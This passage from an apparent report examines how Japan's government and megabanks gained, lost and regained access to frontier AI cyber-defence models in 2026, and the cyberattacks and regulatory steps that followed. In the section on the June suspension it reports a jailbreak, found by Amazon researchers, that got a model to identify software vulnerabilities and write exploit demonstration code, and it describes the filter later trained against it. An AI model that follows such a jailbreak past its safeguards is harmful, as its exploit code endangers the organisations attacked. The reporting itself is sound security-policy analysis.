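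The two weeks ended on May 26 with no announcement. Three days later, according to a Financial Services Agency transcript, Katayama joked that two weeks sometimes turns into four. She also suggested that the Americans were still deciding how to handle a planned executive order on AI, and that Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War, the US defense department, might be another complication.

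### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI was the first to provide access. On May 29 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Katayama that the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber under a memorandum. OpenAI had coordinated the offer with the US government, and Katayama gathered that it did not face the constraints that applied to Anthropic. She would not name the institutions but said they were major ones that were already OpenAI customers.

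Katayama understood that access had been granted and work would now begin. She called the offer meaningful because Japan had previously had no access to frontier AI. In August, Amari still described the offer as a pledge of future access, but Katayama had said on June 24 that OpenAI was already supplying its model. Her account is probably more accurate, since her ministry was following the matter closely.

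Bessent had told Katayama that the US government then counted three models as frontier AI: Mythos, GPT-5.5 and an upcoming version of Google's Gemini. Japan's three offers came from the developers of these models. As Katayama understood it, Washington would set a threshold of trustworthiness and let organizations that met it use such models.

### Anthropic's expansion of June 2

On June 2 Anthropic announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before using the model. Katayama, who had agreed to coordinate the timing, spoke to reporters in Tokyo at 10:45 that night. The new members included the Japanese government and several financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The process had taken three weeks instead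 of the promised two.

Katayama refused to say whether the institutions were the megabanks. She told reporters they could infer the answer, and mentioned the scale of the banks' transactions and the banking industry's rotating leadership as hints. Her hints and the Reuters report from May make it very likely that all three megabanks were included. She did not say which parts of the government would use the model.

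The version offered was Claude Mythos Preview. Katayama said that the institutions now had access but that she did not know when testing would start. She expected outside specialists to do much of the practical work, because only companies like Microsoft or Apple could do all of it themselves. Asked whether Japanese IT vendors had also been given access, she did not directly confirm it but said that the Americans knew which vendors had built the banks' systems.

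She attributed part of the delay to the difficulty of the decision in Washington, because it involved classified information, defense and the position of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan is not a member, so joining the program at this stage was both a diplomatic and a technical success.

### What Washington suspended in June

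A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two new models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, early Saturday morning in Tokyo, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

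The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. It says officials had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) also reported that the government feared people could get around the safeguards.

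Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It repeated the tests in the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in this result, but it named competitors' models that could do the same work, so others can check the claim fairly easily. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

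The US government lifted the restrictions in two steps. A June 26 letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without an export license to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes the organizations as "trusted" American firms. Their Japanese employees could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but Japanese banks still could not. On June 30 the government dropped the license requirement for both models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

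### What Japan lost, and when it came back

The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Japan had been given access to Mythos Preview, so that access should have continued. But Katayama said on June 24 that Mythos was "currently suspended" and that Bessent had told her it would return shortly.

Nobody has publicly explained the mismatch. Anthropic may have planned to give the Japanese institutions Mythos 5 instead of the older model, or it may have withheld Mythos Preview from new foreign users while it negotiated with the government. Katayama may also have been using "Mythos" loosely for Anthropic's newest models. A bank planning for the next interruption would want to know whether Anthropic had stopped a service that the order didn't cover.

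The suspension probably had little practical effect. On June 16, Katayama said that Japan was still setting up its testing environment and that a suspension was not necessarily a major issue at that stage, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She said that "Company A" had suspended general availability, while "Company B" was testing with the Japanese side under a limited release. Company A was evidently Anthropic and Company B was evidently OpenAI, so the banks still had one model to work with.

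The date Japanese access resumed is not public. The legal obstacle ended on June 30, but Anthropic wrote that day that it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations and was still coordinating with the government about its international partners. On July 1 it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention its international partners. Amari's August article treats Japanese access to Mythos as settled, so access had probably resumed by then, though neither Anthropic nor Katayama had confirmed this by early December.

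In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a broader scheme with newer models. The Japanese banks presumably qualify, but none has said publicly which model it now uses or for which systems.

### Katayama's worry about the three days

Katayama was more concerned about the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 than about their suspension. She said on June 16 that making the models available worldwide, even for just three days, might have increased the risk of attack, and that Japan had to plan for the worst case. Japan had raised the release with the United States but had not yet received a precise official explanation.

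Her remark conflated the two models. The public could use Fable 5 during those days, but not Mythos 5. An attacker would therefore have needed to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the jailbreak in the Amazon report gave access only to abilities already available from other models. Anthropic also said that no one had found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of attack skills, and that American government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

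This makes serious harm from the three days unlikely, though Anthropic could not rule out that someone had found a jailbreak and kept it secret. The restored Fable 5 has been on public sale since July 1, so any danger from it would have lasted far longer than the three days Katayama asked about.

### Google's repair tool

The last of the three offers came on June 24, while Anthropic's newest models were still unavailable in Japan. Hiroshi Lockheimer, an executive at Google's parent company, Alphabet, met Katayama in Tokyo and offered the three megabanks CodeMender, an AI tool that finds vulnerabilities, writes patches and automates the repair. Google planned to begin general sales worldwide at the end of July, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) for that day.

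This time Katayama named the recipients. The chief information security officer of Mizuho, whose president chaired the Japanese Bankers Association, was also in the room, and the banks' side accepted the offer there. The officer was presumably Osamu Terai, who also chairs the working group. "Accepted" may overstate what the banks had committed to, since Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google’s Advanced AI Tool* (2026) says only that the three megabanks had become eligible to use the tool.

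Katayama was pleased that the banks could now compare three companies' products. She thought Japan was moving about as fast as the United States and that Europe was still hesitating.

### How a bank uses such a model

A bank's systems contain its own code, code that belongs to the vendors that built them, and open-source code that anyone can read. A bank can usually give its own code to a model, but it may need a vendor's permission to share the vendor's code. Katayama noted that Japanese institutions make relatively heavy use of on-premises systems, which run on machines at the institution's own sites. If much of their software is custom-built, few outsiders have examined it, and a model may find flaws that earlier checks missed.

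The bank's engineers would normally start with a copy of one important system, such as internet banking, in a test environment without real customer data. They remove any passwords or keys left in the code, then tell the model what the system does and ask it to look for ways an outsider could misuse the system. The model reads the code, picks out suspicious parts and, if the engineers let it run the program, tries to attack the program.

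For example, the model might examine the function that lets customers download their statements. If the function checks that the customer has logged in but not that the account number in the request belongs to that customer, anyone with an account could change the number and read another customer's statement. The model would report the line where the check is missing and write a request that demonstrates the flaw.

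A person still has to test whether the model is right. The bank's tester creates two fictional customers, logs in as one and requests the other's statement. If the system sends it, the flaw is real. If another part of the system rejects the request, the report was a false alarm, or at least less urgent than it looked. The tester also looks for other places where the same programmer left out the check, since such mistakes tend to recur.

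The model can then propose a patch that checks whether the account belongs to the customer. This check could lock out a company's accountant who has permission to download statements for several accounts. The bank therefore tests that the stranger's request now fails and the accountant's still works, and has a second engineer review the change before installing it. It should also search its records for anyone who exploited the flaw before the repair.

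If a bank finds a flaw in a vendor's product, it reports the flaw privately and the vendor writes a patch for all its customers. Katayama hoped smaller institutions would benefit this way from models that only the largest could use. But other banks can learn only a general lesson from a flaw in one megabank's custom code.

Glasswing's partners work in much the same way, according to Anthropic's June 2 announcement. They scan their code, bring in outside companies to help sort the findings, and in many cases let Mythos Preview write patches. They also use it to check new software before release. Anthropic said verifying, reporting and patching flaws was now slower than finding them.

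If a model produces 300 vulnerability reports over a weekend and each specialist can check three a day, a bank with five specialists needs 20 working days to check them all, before anyone has installed a patch. The bank could have the model check its own reports first, which would remove many of the false alarms. But if the model's reports rest on a wrong account of how a system works, its checks may repeat the error, so the bank would be unwise to let it dismiss reports about the most important systems without human review.

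The bank's list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws includes instructions for exploiting them, so a thief could use it to attack the bank. The bank and any outside company that stores a copy have to guard the list as carefully as the systems it describes.

### Comparing the three offers

Most of what is known about the terms comes from Katayama and the developers. She summarized contracts she was not a party to, and she knew more about Google's than about the others.

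| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber | CodeMender |
| Announced for Japan | June 2 | May 29 | June 24 |
| Recipients | Government and unnamed financial institutions | Unnamed major financial institutions | The three megabanks |
| Function | General-purpose model that finds flaws, writes patches and simulates attacks | Frontier model for use in cybersecurity | Tool that finds flaws, writes patches and automates repair |
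| Storage of customer data | 30 days for Fable 5; terms for Mythos in Japan not announced | Terms for Japan not announced | No storage and no use in training, according to Katayama |
| Place of processing | Not announced | Not announced | Data centers in Japan |
| Price | Private contract, no payment by the Japanese government | Not announced | Not announced |

The products differ in how much work they leave to the bank. Mythos Preview can do many tasks, from searching code to imitating an intruder, but the bank or its vendor has to organize them. Google built CodeMender for one job and automated more of it. That suits a bank that mainly lacks people to write patches, as long as it still tests the patches CodeMender produces. A bank that wants to know how far an intruder could get inside its network would probably learn more from Mythos. Both guesses rest on little evidence, because no one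 has published a test of all three products on the same banking software.

Price is the least documented part of the arrangements. Katayama said that the government was paying nothing toward the arrangements with Anthropic and was staying out of the private contracts. On June 24 she said she hoped such tools would become more than "an extremely expensive service", which suggests she had heard high prices. She had also asked OpenAI how a bank should account for a patch written by AI. It was not clearly a labor cost, since no one is paid wages to write the patch, but the chips and electricity still cost money.

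Banks also had cheaper options. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses the company's publicly available models to scan code and suggest patches. Any customer can also buy Fable 5, though its safeguards block some legitimate defensive work and pass those requests to a weaker model. A small bank could use these products to look for ordinary flaws, but a security team that needed to demonstrate a complicated attack would still want special access.

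### Keeping source code in Japan

Katayama said the possible transfer of source code abroad had been a major concern in the financial sector. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Someone who has it can see which checks a banking system makes or omits, and can take their time searching it with their own AI model. The code may also reveal the names of internal machines and how a bank connects to its partners.

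To use a model that runs in a developer's data center, a bank has to send the code there. Google had data centers in Japan, so the code did not have to leave the country. Katayama also found it somewhat reassuring that Google's terms ruled out storing customer data or training on it. She said the terms of some other companies, which she did not name, allowed temporary storage.

Under its terms for Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and detect misuse. This is useful when anyone can buy the model, because an attacker may spread the work over many requests that look innocent. Keeping the data is harder to justify to a bank that has already passed a security check, since a thief who got into it could find both the bank's code and the flaws in that code. A promise not to store anything removes most of this danger, which moving the storage to Japan would not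 do.

The code's location matters more legally, because Japanese authorities can more easily protect code that stays in Japan and investigate any leak. But Google is an American company wherever its servers are, and a bank would still have to trust what Google says happens to the code.

### Depending on Washington's consent

Running Mythos 5 in a Tokyo data center would presumably not have protected a bank from an order like the one in June, because the order's terms were so broad. The Commerce Department had required a license for exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and "deemed" exports, which include releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The letter that ended the requirement lists all four, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

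Having three suppliers helps if one of them has a technical failure, raises its prices or has a dispute with its government, but much less if US policy changes, because all three are American. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach to controlling such models volatile and argued that it undercut safety and governance worldwide.

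The US government still has influence over access to the models, even though the June order has ended. To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised designated government agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test it before broad release. Foreign banks may therefore have to wait for that testing. The testing could make the models safer and a sudden recall less likely, but Japan has no formal say in it.

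Katayama responded to this dependence by seeking the best terms from Washington and spreading the risk among American companies. On June 16 she said that if the United States had some authority over what information was disclosed and how, Japan would be satisfied with most-favored treatment, meaning terms as good as any other country's. She also wanted to speed up the testing that was still possible. On June 24, after Google made its offer, she said Japan would choose among the products according to its national interest.

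That was reasonable in June, when Japan had no domestic model of proven equal ability and the banks had barely started. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a model during the ban and positioned it as an alternative to Anthropic's, but the launch does not show that the model could do the same work. Katayama also mentioned a project to develop defensive AI in Japan with the investor Masayoshi Son, but Son's partner in it was OpenAI, so it would not make Japan independent of foreign AI companies.

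Japanese financial institutions were also coming to rely on American AI for work other than cyber defense. The day before the June order, NEC and Anthropic announced that they would develop new business uses of AI with eight financial institutions, according to クラウド Watch's *NECとAnthropic、金融機関8社が連携してAIを活用した新たな価値創出に向けた取り組みを開始* (2026). The eight included the parent company of Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, the Daiwa securities group and several insurers.

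An interruption does more harm the longer a bank has used such a tool. The June suspension probably did Japan little harm because testing had barely begun. A bank that relied on an AI tool for most of its patches would be in serious trouble if it lost the tool during a wave of attacks. A bank can limit the damage by keeping its findings and test programs on its own machines, training staff to write patches without the tool, and making sure it can switch to another supplier within days.

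A bank could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so its code would stay in-house and no supplier could switch the model off. By November this was a serious option, because the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in some British tests. But a bank would have to decide whether to trust a Chinese model's patches in its payment systems. Katayama had also said in June that Japan would need to consider how people might misuse Chinese open-source products.

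## Flaws found and attacks suffered since May 2026

The flood of vulnerabilities that the working group expected in May arrived within weeks. Attacks on Japanese companies also rose sharply in the autumn, but most of the known victims were not banks, and it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

### More flaws and more patches

The best public measure of the surge in reported flaws is the US government's vulnerability database. Kitayama reported that its total for the year was on course to pass 100,000. The database added 57,908 entries in the year to the end of August, or about 7,200 a month, which would put the full-year total near 87,000. Reaching 100,000 would require a further increase, to more than 10,500 a month from September.

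Kitayama's example of an unnamed large bank better shows the workload inside banks. The bank installed over a year's worth of patches in one summer, which is more than four times its usual rate if the summer is counted as three months. Some of those patches may have been old, because the group had also told banks to clear their backlogs.

Much less is public about flaws in the banks' own systems. According to a claim that circulated in Russian, large Japanese banks had by August found twice as many vulnerabilities as a year earlier. It is unclear where the claim came from, which banks it covers, or who counted the vulnerabilities. They could be mistakes in the banks' own code, published flaws in products the banks bought, or the results of security tests.

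Even a reliable count of that kind would be hard to interpret, because it can rise when a bank searches better or when its systems get weaker. Suppose a bank's systems contain 1,000 flaws and its yearly tests find 100 of them. The next year it buys a better tool, which finds 200. Its systems are no weaker, and once the bank has repaired the flaws it found, it is safer than it would have been with the old tool. But the bank would also have found 200 if it had kept the old tool and its systems had acquired another 1,000 flaws. To check the cause of the increase, the bank could run the old tool again. If that still finds about 100, the increase comes from the better tool.

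More detailed figures are available for South Korea. Using data its financial supervisor gave a lawmaker's office, 서 and 박 (2026), in *AI 해킹 비상… 은행 4777건 취약점 드러났다*, reported 4,777 vulnerabilities at 20 banks, some of which the banks had left open for a long time. In penetration tests, where specialists attack a bank's systems with its permission, the number of flaws rose by more than 20 percent in 2025 and was 952 in the first eight months of 2026, according to 예 (2026), in *은행 '보안 구멍' 20% 늘었는데 정보보호 투자는 되레 줄어*. The 2025 increase came before Mythos, so frontier AI would not necessarily be the cause of a rise at Japanese banks either. The long-neglected flaws are a better indicator of danger than the total. The FSA has described similar neglect at Japanese firms, but does not appear to have published how many flaws they left open or for how long.

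On October 21, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Mizuho Financial Group was among the companies that took emergency measures, according to Bloomberg's *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026). Several websites restricted their services as a precaution, according to *A Wave of Data Leaks in Japan* (Allen, 2026). The group had asked banks to prepare for similar restrictions.

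Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. Fast patching may be the reason, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on real websites than people feared. Mizuho's response shows that a megabank group could act within days on a flaw that researchers had found with AI. It is unknown how many smaller lenders acted as quickly.

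### The autumn attacks

In May, Japan's megabanks were preparing for AI-driven attacks in the autumn, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Yellow summarized in *Japan's Megabanks Brace For Claude Mythos Cyberattacks This Fall*. The attacks came, but they mainly hit other companies.

By October 12, more than 20 large Japanese companies had disclosed attacks within a few weeks, according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). The car-sharing service Times Car lost data from about 6.6 million member accounts, including images of driving licenses. The railway company JR East lost the email addresses of 1.67 million customers. The convenience-store chain Lawson and the secondhand bookseller Bookoff also reported leaks.

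On October 7 IDC Frontier, a cloud company owned by SoftBank, reported ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The resulting outage affected 495 companies and local governments and stopped a food distributor's logistics system at 17 sites. A bank that relies on a shared computing center could suffer a similar outage even if no one attacked the bank itself.

Martins (2026), in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan*, put the year's attacks on major sectors at over 100 by late October. Such totals depend partly on when companies disclose attacks. A company may discover an intrusion months after it began, or may decide to disclose one after seeing competitors do so. Some attacks announced in the autumn could therefore date from the summer. Ransomware figures are less affected because a company can hardly hide that its systems have stopped. The National Police Agency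 had logged a record 123 ransomware incidents.

Financial firms were among the victims from August on. 三村 (2026) reported an intrusion at 01 Bank in *01銀行、不正アクセスで顧客の情報漏洩* and a much larger leak at the insurer Aflac in *アフラック生命、サイバー攻撃で漏洩した口座情報を金融機関へ提供 約22万人が情報漏洩 対象*.

| Firm | Business | Reported loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 Bank | Bank | Customer identifiers and email addresses of up to 100 companies | 三村 |
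| Aflac Life Insurance Japan | Insurer | Data on about 4.4 million people, with bank account details for about 220,000 | 三村 |
| Rakuten Securities | Broker | Login IDs for up to 11.25 million accounts; names, addresses, income and other details for about 4.47 million | Allen |
| Daiwa Securities | Broker | Customer data | Stanciuc |
| GMO Internet Group's trading platform | Currency trading | Customer data, which hackers claimed to have published | Anderson and colleagues |

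01 Bank is the only bank among the victims, and its loss was by far the smallest of those for which there is a figure. It closed the route the intruder had used and brought in outside specialists, but at the end of August it still did not know which customers' data had been stolen.

Aflac's leak still created work for banks, because the insurer held the account details of customers who paid their premiums by direct debit. After consulting Japan's privacy regulator, Aflac passed the details of the 220,000 people to their financial institutions, which could then match the accounts and watch them for fraud. Banks thus had to guard against the results of a breach that patching their own systems could not have prevented.

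Rakuten Securities had copied real customer data into a test environment to check a system upgrade, without disguising it. The copy included people who had closed their accounts. A criminal could use the leaked data to write a fairly convincing message that addresses someone by name and mentions their employer and bank. The case complicates the working group's advice, because a firm that installs more patches also needs to run more tests, and test systems often have weaker protection than real ones. A bank that sets up test environments in a hurry should fill them with invented customer data.

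No public report describes an attack during these months that emptied accounts at a megabank or stopped its payments. On October 23 the Bank of Japan judged the financial system stable as a whole, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *日銀「金融システムは安定」、株価など3指標が過熱示す「赤」 AI投資の調整も試算*. The bank's report uses 14 indicators of overheating or stagnation in financial activity, such as stock prices, so it does not measure cyber defenses. But it suggests that two months of leaks had not caused the loss of confidence Katayama feared in April.

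### The KARTE breach

The largest known exposure of megabank customers' data came through KARTE, a marketing tool that the Japanese company PLAID has run since 2015. Businesses use it to track what visitors do on their websites and tailor what those visitors see. In November PLAID announced that an unidentified intruder had tried several ways to get in, found a flaw in the processing behind a publicly reachable route, and accessed KARTE's administration panel.

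According to PLAID figures reported by Allen, the intruder had access to data that 570 companies had synchronized with KARTE, user behavior records from 487 companies, and login credentials that 754 companies used for related services such as sending email. These groups overlap, so the full extent is hard to state. Data from up to 409 companies may also have leaked from a cache, a temporary store that the system keeps overwriting. PLAID is treating anything that may have passed through the cache since the intrusion as potentially leaked.

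Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation reported losing 14 million records containing birth dates, age bands, gender and other markers. MUFG Bank reported losing about 6.5 million, which included gender, age and area of residence but no names or email addresses. Marui Group, which runs department stores and a credit card business, reported 17 million lost records, and the fashion site ZOZOTOWN reported 15.18 million affected customers.

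A birth date and an area of residence are not enough to empty a bank account. The email credentials are potentially more dangerous, because someone who controls a company's real sending service can send phishing messages that pass the usual checks for forged senders. It is unclear whether the 754 companies include any banks.

The KARTE intrusion supports the group's general warning about suppliers, but the advice to be ready to stop using another company's flawed software would not have helped much. The flaw was in PLAID's system, so banks could not patch it. A bank could disconnect the tool once it heard about the intrusion, but that would protect only later data, not what the intruder had already copied.

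KARTE was also unlikely to be on any bank's list of priority systems. A marketing tool can fail for a week without delaying payments, so a bank that ranks systems by the importance of the service will put it near the bottom. Ranking by the amount of customer data would have put it much higher. The group's criteria, exposure to the internet and support for important services, are better suited to attacks that disrupt a bank's operations than to attacks that steal information.

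Sending the supplier less data would have limited the loss most reliably. Sumitomo Mitsui's records held both birth dates and age bands, though an age band is usually enough to decide which advertisement to show someone. MUFG Bank's customers were less exposed because their leaked records did not include names. The nine short-term measures deal mainly with patching, intruders and suspension, so reducing the data sent to suppliers needs separate measures.

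Japanese privacy law requires companies to supervise those who process personal data for them, so the banks share responsibility for what happened at PLAID. But the law requires companies only to make an effort to delete data they no longer need, and sets no penalty if they don't.

### How much of this was AI?

Anderson and colleagues described the autumn wave as "AI-powered". Experts told them that AI agents and open-source hacking tools had made it easier for criminals to exploit Japan's outdated systems and get past the language barrier. The point about language is plausible, because clumsy Japanese used to give foreign criminals away and ordinary chatbots now write the language fluently. But that help does not require a model like Mythos, and it has little to do with the flood of vulnerabilities that worried the working group.

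Tom Kellermann of TrendAI, a unit of Trend Micro, attributed many of the attacks to Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin. He said they were suspected of working with North Korean hackers in some cases. Both groups were extorting companies well before Anthropic announced Mythos, so their involvement alone is not evidence that the attacks used AI.

Gooding (2026) makes the most direct claim in *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan as Researchers Trace AI-Assisted Intrusions*, an article for the security company Socket. If the researchers are right, criminals used AI in at least some of the intrusions. But "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a person asking a chatbot to correct a script to an agent navigating a network on its own. Socket and Trend Micro also both sell protection against such attacks.

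Prompts that investigators recovered from an attacker's server, or an AI developer's records of an account that took part in an attack, would be better evidence that an attacker used AI. Speed is a weaker sign, since ordinary scripts are fast too. The KARTE intruder, who tried one route after another until one worked, could have been an AI agent or a patient person. No public evidence appears to connect Mythos itself to any of the breaches at financial firms.

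AI could still have made the wave of attacks larger without leaving much trace in any single case. If a group needs half as much labor for each intrusion, it can attack twice as many companies with the same people and methods. Investigators at each company would see a familiar attack. The increase would appear only in the total number of reported attacks, which also depends on how much companies disclose and how many criminals target Japan.

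### What the FSA did after June

The FSA (金融庁) kept repeating the May advice, with some additions. On June 10, it warned asset managers that AI could let unskilled attackers carry out sophisticated attacks. It also said the government's coming financial strategy would treat defense against such threats as an investment in financial infrastructure, alongside blockchain-based payments. The Cabinet Secretariat published the strategy on July 21.

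The agency's most concrete step was its October 9 alert. The same day, the National Cybersecurity Office told ministries, local authorities and companies to update their software, use strong passwords and tighten security among their suppliers, Stanciuc reported. It also warned that some attackers were posing as cyber defenders. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party held an emergency meeting, where the head of its cybersecurity team spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". The party later called for an emergency task force on AI defenses, according to Martins.

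In its alert, the FSA (金融庁) asked institutions to review their defenses in light of the cybersecurity office's warning and any new information about the attackers' methods. It specifically mentioned suppliers and the ability to respond to an incident, and told firms to correct any weakness promptly. Banks had at most about six weeks to act before the KARTE breach became public, and the intruder may already have been inside.

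The other two requests concerned identity documents. A customer can open an account remotely by sending pictures of a driving license and their own face. Someone with stolen license images, like those from Times Car, could try to open accounts in other people's names and use them to move stolen money. The FSA therefore asked staff to look again for anything unnatural in either picture. From April 1, 2027, new rules will abolish the use of document pictures and in principle require institutions to read the document's chip, which is much harder to fake. The agency asked institutions to switch as early as they could. Stanciuc, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the FSA had told banks to accept only documents with a chip, but the alert does not go that far, since it still explains how to check pictures in the meantime.

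This was a sensible response to events, because the pressing danger in October was what criminals could do at a bank with data from a car-sharing company, while the May request had been about keeping attackers out of banks.

The working group had left automating vulnerability management for later, and banks struggling with the summer's patches could have used more detailed advice on it. The October alert came more than three weeks after the FSA set out its annual strategic priorities in mid-September, and it did not refer firms to any such advice.

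### Why the group's effect is hard to measure

The usual way to estimate the working group's effect is to compare institutions that received its advice with similar ones that did not. No such comparison exists within finance, because the authorities sent the request to financial institutions throughout Japan on the same day.

Other things changed at almost the same time. The government's joint alert had gone out four days earlier, and the largest institutions began to gain access to AI models a week later. Security departments across the country had also read about Mythos. A bank that patched faster in August may have been responding to any of these, or to the number of patches it had to install.

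It is also unclear from the attacks whether the working group's advice helped. Banks appear to have lost less than retailers and brokers, but they already had stricter rules and larger security budgets before the group existed. A serious breach at a bank would not have proved the advice useless, because there might have been more breaches without it. The public also seldom hears about attacks that were stopped, for example by a new firewall rule.

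Data on how long banks take to install patches would help most, if it included flaws they had not yet repaired. Suppose a bank has 100 flaws in its priority systems. It repairs 80 in five days each, and the other 20 are still open after 60 days. The average repair time is five days. But the repaired flaws were open for a total of 400 days and the unrepaired ones for 1,200, so the average leaves out three-quarters of the exposure. A bank could also lower its average by abandoning difficult repairs.

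The FSA would also need to know how many outages the patches caused. It already collects reports of system failures and could ask firms to mark those that followed a patch and say whether they had shortened testing. It would need the number of patches too. A bank that goes from one failure in 100 patches to three in 400 has tripled its failures, but its failure rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

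Compliance figures broken down by size of institution would show whether the advice worked for lenders with few specialists. The agency surveyed firms about its 2025 request on the criminal use of accounts within a few months of making it, so it has experience with such surveys. It would have to ask for dates and records, because a bank can truthfully answer that it has "considered" proactive suspension after a ten-minute discussion. If 100 small lenders use one computing center and all report the same patch date, their answers are evidence about only one operator.

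With figures like these, companies outside finance could serve as a rough comparison. Power companies, for example, were covered by the joint alert of May 18 but did not get the FSA's request. If, say, the typical time to patch fell from 20 days to 12 at banks and from 30 to 25 at power companies, the banks' extra three days of improvement would be a first estimate of what the efforts specific to finance had added. That estimate would combine the effects of the request and the AI models. Comparing banks that had the models with banks that did not would only partly separate the two effects, because the models went to some of the country's largest institutions, which also had the most people to install patches.

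## How the G7 and regulators elsewhere addressed the same threat

A Japanese bank that carries out all nine short-term measures still depends on companies and markets abroad. It runs foreign software, may rent computing power from an American cloud provider, and trades with banks in London and New York. The FSA can supervise the Japanese bank but cannot set repair priorities for a German one.

Chapel, Cho and colleagues, writing for the US Federal Reserve, noted that one technology provider may serve hundreds of financial institutions and be a single point of failure for many of them. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of losing its payment system during a wave of attacks. If the systems fail independently, the chance that three or more fail together is about 1 in 8,800. If all ten banks use one provider with the same 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail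 together is 1 in 100. Each bank's own risk is the same either way, so a supervisor who examines banks one at a time will miss the difference. If half the banks are abroad, the supervisor may not know which of them use the provider.

### Japan in the G7 talks

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The group advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada). The FSA's website carries a Japanese translation of the full statement, *「G7 サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる AI 及びサイバーセキュリティに関するステートメント」の仮訳*.

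The experts foresaw much of what worried officials in 2026. They wrote that AI could help attackers develop exploits automatically, and that a serious incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions. They also expected institutions with little AI expertise to be disproportionately exposed. But they said the statement was neither guidance nor a regulatory expectation. It lists questions for firms to consider, such as whether their incident plans account for attackers who use AI.

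At the G7 finance meeting in Paris on May 18, 2026, Katayama described the rapid progress of Mythos and the models that OpenAI and Google were about to release, and stressed the need for quick patching, according to the Financial Services Agency. The next day she said the ministers had agreed to strengthen information exchange among G7 experts and identify best practices, according to the agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). The official G7 communiqué (2026) is slightly weaker, since the experts were to do this "where appropriate". But it did mention frontier AI, which the official accounts of the ministers' April meetings had not.

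The G7 heads of government repeated the assignment at their summit in Evian, France, on June 17. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) also asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. The May communiqué had mentioned talks with financial institutions but not with technology companies, which already had a third of the seats in Japan's working group.

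Katayama told Jiji Press in an interview that the G7 would discuss criteria for deciding which systems financial institutions should fix first (*Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards*, July 2, 2026). She gave measures against money laundering and deposit outflows as examples of critical areas. She hoped to act as a bridge between the United States and Europe in these talks.

Common criteria for what to repair first would be most useful to vendors with customers in several countries. If Japanese banks put payments first and German banks put internet banking first, a vendor that serves both has to choose between them or divide its engineers. With shared criteria, the vendor could plan its work before the patches arrived. But banks everywhere would then ask for the same repairs first. Attackers could also use a detailed public list to see which systems banks meant to repair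 last.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter

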